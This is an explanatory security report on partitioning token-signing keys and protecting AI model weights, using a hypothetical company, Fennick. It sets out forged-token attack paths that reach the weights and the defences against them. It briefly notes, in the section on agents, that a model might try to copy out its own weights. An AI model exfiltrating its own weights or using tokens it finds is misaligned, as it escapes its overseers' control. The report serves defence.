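| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 3,600 characters | 18 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 4,700 characters | 26 MB |
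| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 6,500 characters | 35 MB |

Browsers generally limit a cookie to about 4,096 bytes, so an application that keeps the nurse's token in a cookie could store one signed with ML-DSA-44, but not one signed with the stronger ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87. Many web servers also reject a request header longer than about 8,000 characters. The token signed with ML-DSA-87 would fit within that limit, but might not if it also listed dozens of the nurse's groups.

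With larger keys, a separate key set file for each customer works better than a pooled list. A customer's key set with one ML-DSA-65 key is less than 3 KB. A pooled list of 10,000 such keys would be 26 MB and would change about 110 times a day, so an application would have to keep downloading it to stay up to date.

Cloud services differ in their support for post-quantum signatures. AWS (2025) added ML-DSA to its key-management service in June 2025. It offers all three strengths and allows 1,000 operations a second by default, the same as for RSA. Vercel's list of supported methods in September 2026 included no post-quantum ones. Until every relying party can check the new signatures, Fennick may need both an RSA key and an ML-DSA key for each customer, which would double its storage bill at AWS to $240,000 a year.

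### Microsoft's partitioning programme

The largest public attempt to divide signing keys more finely is part of Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that began in November 2023. One of its objectives is to "adopt more fine-grained partitioning of identity signing keys and platform keys". Microsoft expects this to limit the damage if someone steals one group of keys. It also acknowledges some of the extra work, since each partition needs tight access controls and continuous checks that only the right services can use its keys.

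Microsoft says it put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the programme for 11 months. That figure covers everything from employees' logins to network equipment, and Microsoft gives no separate figure for signing keys.

Microsoft's reports give much more detail about how it stores keys and checks tokens than about how it divides the keys. By September 2024, Microsoft was automatically replacing its access-token signing keys in its public and US government clouds, with nobody handling them. The table shows what else it has reported. Its percentages are the share of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own applications that a standard library checks.

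| Report | Tokens checked by a standard library | Progress on partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 73% | none listed in the section on identities |
| April 2025 | 90% | none mentioned in the announcement |
| November 2025 | more than 94% | "implemented for many key types" |
| July 2026 | no figure in the summary | none mentioned in the summary |

The share of tokens outside the standard library fell from 27% to less than 6% in just over a year. The share is measured by token count, so a few rarely used applications could hold sensitive data and barely affect it.

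The overall scores don't show how far the partitioning has got. In Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025), five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target, three were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress, but the summary doesn't name them. Paul Robichaux, writing about an earlier report in Practical 365's *Practical Protection*, finds it hard to tell from the outside whether the initiative is working, and cautions smaller organisations against copying Microsoft's measures, many of which suit its own systems and budget.

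In its fullest statement about partitioning, Microsoft adds only that it has "limited" the scope "for sensitive keys". This could mean that each sensitive key now signs for fewer customers or services, or that Microsoft has so far partitioned only a few of its sensitive keys. All organisations in its public cloud still shared signing keys in 2025, so the partitioning it reported that November is probably based on something else, such as the type of token or the service that uses it. Microsoft could clear this up by publishing how many organisations each key can sign for. That wouldn't help an attacker, since anyone can already compare its public key sets.

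## A dedicated key for systems that can reach model weights

Fennick already has a separate signing key for its weight store, but a thief who steals the key for the staff's Console can still get into the store by creating a staff account in the Console. If the store's key shares a signing service or administrators with other keys, an attacker who takes over the service or an administrator's account can also use the store's key. To protect the weights better, Fennick can set up a weight-access issuer with its own key, administrators and list of users, and have the systems that can reach the weights accept only its tokens.

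### Why Fennick can't recall stolen weights

RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, distinguishes an AI model, which consists of its architecture and trained weights, from an AI system built with it. Assistant is a system in this sense, and the hospital's staff can use it without receiving the weights.

Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Its estimate for running a model works out at less than a cent per thousand words. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but RAND notes that the structure of the weights might reveal it.

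Fennick can withdraw a stolen signing key, and the thief's copy becomes useless once relying parties stop accepting it. Stolen weights, however, keep working, and the thief can share copies or run them on other computers, where Fennick can't restrict or monitor their use. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly.

Copying the weights doesn't take long either. RAND puts the size of leading models in the terabytes. If Fennick's model takes up two terabytes, the copying time depends on the connection:

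```
1 gigabit a second:      16,000 seconds = 4.4 hours
10 gigabits a second:     1,600 seconds = 27 minutes
```

An attacker who forges a token at midnight could copy all of the model's weights before the first engineer arrives. Even if Fennick replaced the key every day, the replacement would usually come too late to prevent the theft.

### Which systems can reach the weights

RAND considers five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, a public service, and installation on another organisation's premises. In each, several systems can expose the weights.

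| System | How an attacker could get the weights through it |
|---|---|
| Weight store and its backups | copy the files |
| Training cluster | copy the versions that the servers save during training |
| Research servers, for further training or for studying the model's inner workings | read the weights from memory or disk |
| Inference servers, which run the model for users | read the weights from memory or disk |
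| Deployment pipeline | install a program that sends the weights out |
| Key-management service | decrypt an encrypted copy |
| Administrative tools, such as the console of a cloud provider | copy a server's disk, or grant access to any system above |

It's easy to overlook the last three rows, because these systems may never hold the weights themselves.

Assistant depends on the model but isn't in the table, because it sends questions to the inference servers and gets back only text. The inference servers therefore need two interfaces. One accepts ordinary tokens, takes questions and returns text. The other loads weights and changes settings, and accepts tokens only from the weight-access issuer. RAND likewise points out that most uses of a model don't require free read access to all the weights, so a company can protect the weights with interfaces that make them harder to copy.

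Every extra copy of the weights adds systems that can reach them. RAND warns that thieves can still take the weights if a less secure copy exists, however secure everything else is. Fennick's test system holds made-up customer data, but if it also held the real model, it would be as attractive a target as the commercial system. Fennick should give it a small dummy model instead. If another organisation runs the model on its own premises, that organisation's administrators can reach the weights, and Fennick's issuer can't stop them.

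### Setting up the issuer

Fennick can set up the weight-access issuer in six steps.

1. Generate the key, `weights-01`, in a hardware security module that holds no other signing key, and run the issuer on its own servers. Don't back up the key. If the module fails, Fennick can create a new key and lose only the tokens from the last few minutes. (The key that encrypts the weights does need a backup, because losing it could mean losing the model.)
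2. Appoint administrators who don't run the company's sign-on, and give the sign-on administrators no power over this issuer. Require two people for each change.
3. Configure every system in the table to accept this issuer alone. There are few enough of them that Fennick can install the verification key by hand, so nobody can add a key by tampering with a web address.
4. Make each token valid for ten minutes, one system and one operation. A researcher has to use it within that time to open a session or start a job, and must log in again to get another.
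5. Set up an emergency route that doesn't depend on the company's sign-on.
6. Sign a test token with the company's staff key, write the weight-access issuer's name in it, and confirm that every system rejects it. Confirm too that Fennick's other applications reject tokens signed with `weights-01`.

The weight store's settings are then short:

```
issuer       https://weights.fennick.example
keys         weights-01, from a local file
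algorithm    RS256
audience     weight-store
```

The ten-minute limit is stricter than the hour that the draft NIST guidance allows for ordinary tokens. For high-risk applications, Galluzzo and Regenscheid also suggest in that draft that tokens be single-use or very short-lived. Programs need tokens too, but a training job can run for weeks without interruption because its servers hold a credential in hardware and request a new token each time they load or save the weights.

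Systems that can reach model weights can also fetch each token directly from the issuer, as in the variant of OpenID Connect where the browser carries only a short code. A thief who had copied the `weights-01` key would then also have to break into the issuer or its connection to the weight store. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise against passing tokens through the browser in high-risk uses. Even if 500 servers each fetched a token every ten minutes, the issuer would handle less than one extra request a second.

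Experts told RAND that even in well-defended companies, some people may have "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys, for emergencies or legal reasons. RAND is particularly concerned about this because the access bypasses many other defences, and some of the departments that hold it know little about technology.

Fennick's emergency route should also work when the weight-access issuer is down. Fennick could keep two hardware credentials in safes at different offices, under the control of different people. Together, the credentials would open a local account on the weight store and set off an alarm. The account could stop servers and install a new verification key, but it couldn't export the weights. Fennick would replace both credentials after each use.

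### How company sign-on can undo the partition

Fennick's researchers already log in to the company's sign-on every morning. The easiest way to let them use the new issuer is to accept their company tokens there, but this undoes the partition. Suppose a thief has copied `staff-01`, the key that signs the company's staff tokens:

1. The thief forges a company token for a researcher who is allowed to use the weights, and writes under `amr` that the researcher logged in with a hardware key.
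2. The thief presents the token to the weight-access issuer, which checks it against the company's key set and finds the signature valid.
3. The issuer finds the researcher on its list of users and issues a token for the weight store, signed with `weights-01`.
4. The weight store checks this token, which is genuine, and lets the thief in.

The thief didn't have to attack the hardware module that holds `weights-01`. Having the weight store fetch tokens from the issuer wouldn't help either, because the issuer did create this token.

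Companies can easily make this mistake because single sign-on is standard advice. RAND includes it in the lowest of its five security levels, but lists it under the company's network and other assets, not under the weights.

Fennick can fix this by having the weight-access issuer ignore company tokens and authenticate each researcher directly. At each login, the issuer sends a fresh random value, and the researcher's hardware security key signs it. The issuer checks the signature against the public key in its own records. A thief who has only `staff-01` can't produce that signature.

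Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe two methods of this kind. In one, the relying party keeps its own record of each user's hardware credential. In the other, called a holder-of-key assertion, the identity provider's token names a credential, such as a certificate on a smart card, and the user proves possession of it. A forger can get around the second method by naming their own certificate in the token, unless the relying party also confirms with an independent authority that the certificate belongs to the researcher. The first method is therefore safer for Fennick. Galluzzo and Regenscheid expect both methods to be too inconvenient for most systems, but consider them a good option where the risk of forgery makes a relying party doubt an identity provider's logins.

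Direct authentication works only if the thief can't register a new hardware key. If researchers register their keys on a web page behind the company's sign-on, or the help desk sends reset links to their work email, the thief can use a forged company token to open the page or the email, register a key and log in with it. The issuer's administrators should enrol researchers and replace lost keys in person. They should also keep their own list of who may use the weights, so that someone who takes over the company's staff directory can't add names to the list.

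Approval by a second person can also help if the approver signs with an enrolled hardware key and the weight store checks the signature itself. If the approver only clicks a button in the company's chat program, the thief can forge a company token for the approver too. If only the issuer checks the approval, a thief who has stolen `weights-01` can skip it by forging a token. With the weight store checking, that thief also needs the approver's hardware key.

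The table compares these arrangements. It assumes that the weight store accepts tokens directly instead of fetching them from the issuer.

| How a researcher gets access | Thief with the company's staff key | Thief with `weights-01` |
|---|---|---|
| company token | gets the weights | gets the weights |
| hardware key, registered through company sign-on | gets the weights after registering a key | gets the weights |
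| hardware key, enrolled in person | can't get in | gets the weights |
| the same, plus an approval that the issuer checks | can't get in | gets the weights |
| the same, plus an approval that the weight store checks | can't get in | also needs the approver's hardware key |

In-person enrolment is enough to stop a thief who has the company key, and it takes little work for a few dozen researchers. The extra approval matters only if someone steals `weights-01` or a researcher turns dishonest.

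A thief who has the company key may still be able to reach the weights through other systems. If the cloud provider's console accepts company tokens, the thief can use it to copy an inference server's disk without contacting the weight-access issuer. If the deployment pipeline installs any change that an engineer approves with a company login, the thief can approve a program that sends the weights out. Fennick has to check each system in the earlier table for a route like this.

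### What published guidance requires

RAND based its security levels on written sources and interviews with more than 30 experts. Each level is meant to stop stronger attackers than the one before and includes all the measures from earlier levels. The table lists some of the measures for access to weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | access controls and an access log |
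| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attacks | hardware security keys for sensitive operations; weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders | approval by several people; interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers | isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network; no alternative way to retrieve keys |

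RAND's overviews of the five security levels don't mention a separate token issuer or signing key. SL3 comes close by requiring dedicated devices for weights and "weight security data". Those devices could reasonably include the server that issues tokens for access to the weights. Another RAND list of controls recommends encrypting weights and restricting access by role. These controls won't stop someone who can forge company tokens if the weight store reads the role from such a token.

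RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is now working out how to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include decision-makers at AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The group published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with no outside connections, where the systems with direct access to the most sensitive models sit in still more isolated "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single building or site, and only tested and signed software may run there. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network, and large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical media.

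The draft's sections on access control and authentication require that two people authorise sensitive operations and that AI chips prove their identity with keys built into the hardware, but they contain no rule about identity providers or token-signing keys. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions will build on existing government standards, so they could add a rule on signing keys.

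The company would need a separate identity provider for the isolated network anyway, because a sign-on service on the internet can't issue tokens inside a network it has no connection to. But the isolated network also includes offices where researchers run experiments. If one identity provider served both the offices and the enclaves, the key that signs tokens for the offices could also sign tokens that give access to the weights.

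The draft NIST guidance comes closest to requiring a separate key. If an organisation treats the systems that can reach model weights as a segment, the draft's rules on key scope call for a key that works only in that segment. But under the draft, each organisation defines its own segments, and NIST didn't write it for AI companies in general.

### AI agents that hold tokens

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks, such as fixing software, largely on its own. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) says companies are rapidly deploying agents as AI matures. Agents need tokens to use other systems. NIST warns that agents carrying API keys and tokens across networks create a growing risk of leaks. It also warns that people often leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs.

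Suppose a Fennick researcher asks a coding agent to find out why a training job crashed. If the agent runs on the researcher's laptop under the researcher's account, it can use any session or token it finds there, including one for the training cluster. A separate signing key won't keep the agent out of the cluster, because it doesn't need to forge a token.

Fennick can keep agents away from the weights in three ways:

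- It can give agents their own accounts and their own issuer, which the weight systems reject. If an agent leaks a token, Fennick can then withdraw the agents' key without logging out any staff.
- It can let researchers open sessions on weight systems only from dedicated computers where no agents run.
- It can tie each token for a weight system to the researcher's hardware key, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

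The agent can still help with the crashed job. The training cluster can export its error logs to an ordinary server, where the agent reads them and proposes a fix. Two engineers then review the change before the deployment pipeline installs it.

Thiergart and colleagues separate agents from weights in a similar way. They expect models to design and run research experiments, and require these experiments to run in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. They also ban interactive coding inside the enclaves. The servers that compute an agent's answers need the weights, so they have to be in an enclave, but the code the agent writes runs elsewhere.

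The draft standard treats a model that tries to copy out its own weights as an insider threat, but it doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat. Its access-control and authentication sections don't specify who should issue agents' tokens.

NIST may fill this gap. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on identities for software and AI agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the project will apply NIST's guidance on protecting tokens. The rules on key scope could then extend to the issuers that agents use.

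### Thefts that a separate key doesn't prevent

A researcher who decides to sell the weights already has a genuine token. Fennick can reduce this risk by giving fewer people access, but the experts RAND interviewed disagreed on how far to go. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of authorised people, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease the trade-off between security and access by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

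Malware on an inference server doesn't need a token either, since the server already holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to decrypt weights only inside the chip, where the rest of the server can't read them. They report that commercial chips don't yet meet this requirement. A bug in a weight system's token check could also let an attacker in without any key, as the 2026 flaw in SharePoint did.

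Limiting how fast data can leave helps against all of these thefts, because it works the same way whoever sends the data. Thiergart and colleagues require a limit built into the hardware at the edge of each enclave. Suppose Fennick wants the theft of its two-terabyte model to take at least a year:

```
2 terabytes / 365 days                       = 63 kilobytes a second
63 kilobytes a second / 6 bytes per word     = about 10,500 words a second
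```

If the model writes each answer at ten words a second, the enclave can send about 1,000 answers at once. That may be plenty for internal research but far too little for a popular public service. RAND's experts heatedly debated such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate work.

A weight-access issuer also doesn't stop people from using a model without permission, because sending queries to a model doesn't require a token for its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. To prevent this kind of misuse, a company has to control the ordinary tokens that let people query the model.

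The methods used to build a model need separate protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain knowledge of them. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can reveal some of it in a short conversation. Fennick can require tokens from a single issuer for access to its weights, but that doesn't protect what its researchers know.

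### Delays and lock-outs for researchers

Researchers who work with the weights every day will notice the extra logins. Suppose Fennick has 40 such researchers and each opens five sessions a day. Logging in with a hardware key takes 20 seconds, and a second person takes 15 minutes on average to approve a request.

| Check | When Fennick requires it | Total time per day for all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| hardware key | every session | 1.1 hours |
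| second person's approval | every session | 50 hours |
| second person's approval | only for copying weights to another system, twice a day | 0.5 hours |

Using the hardware key takes each researcher less than two minutes a day. Waiting for approval before every session would take an hour and a quarter, and the approvers would probably start approving requests without reading them. Fennick should therefore require approval only for the few operations that can move the weights or change who has access.

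A researcher who loses a hardware key can't log in until an administrator enrols a new one in person. Fennick can avoid most of these delays by enrolling two keys for each researcher and keeping one in a safe at the office.

If the issuer goes down, jobs that are already running can continue, but an inference server that restarts during the outage can't load the weights, so customers may lose service too. Fennick can run a second copy of the issuer at another site with its own key, `weights-02`, and have the weight systems accept both keys. This avoids copying `weights-01` between sites, but it gives a thief two keys to try to steal.

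If the rules slow their work too much, researchers may copy the weights to a more convenient server, where the issuer no longer protects them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture. Fennick can avoid much of this friction by letting researchers test ideas on smaller, less sensitive models. Thiergart and colleagues leave lower-risk models outside the Weight Enclaves, and Fennick's researchers could use such models with their ordinary company tokens.
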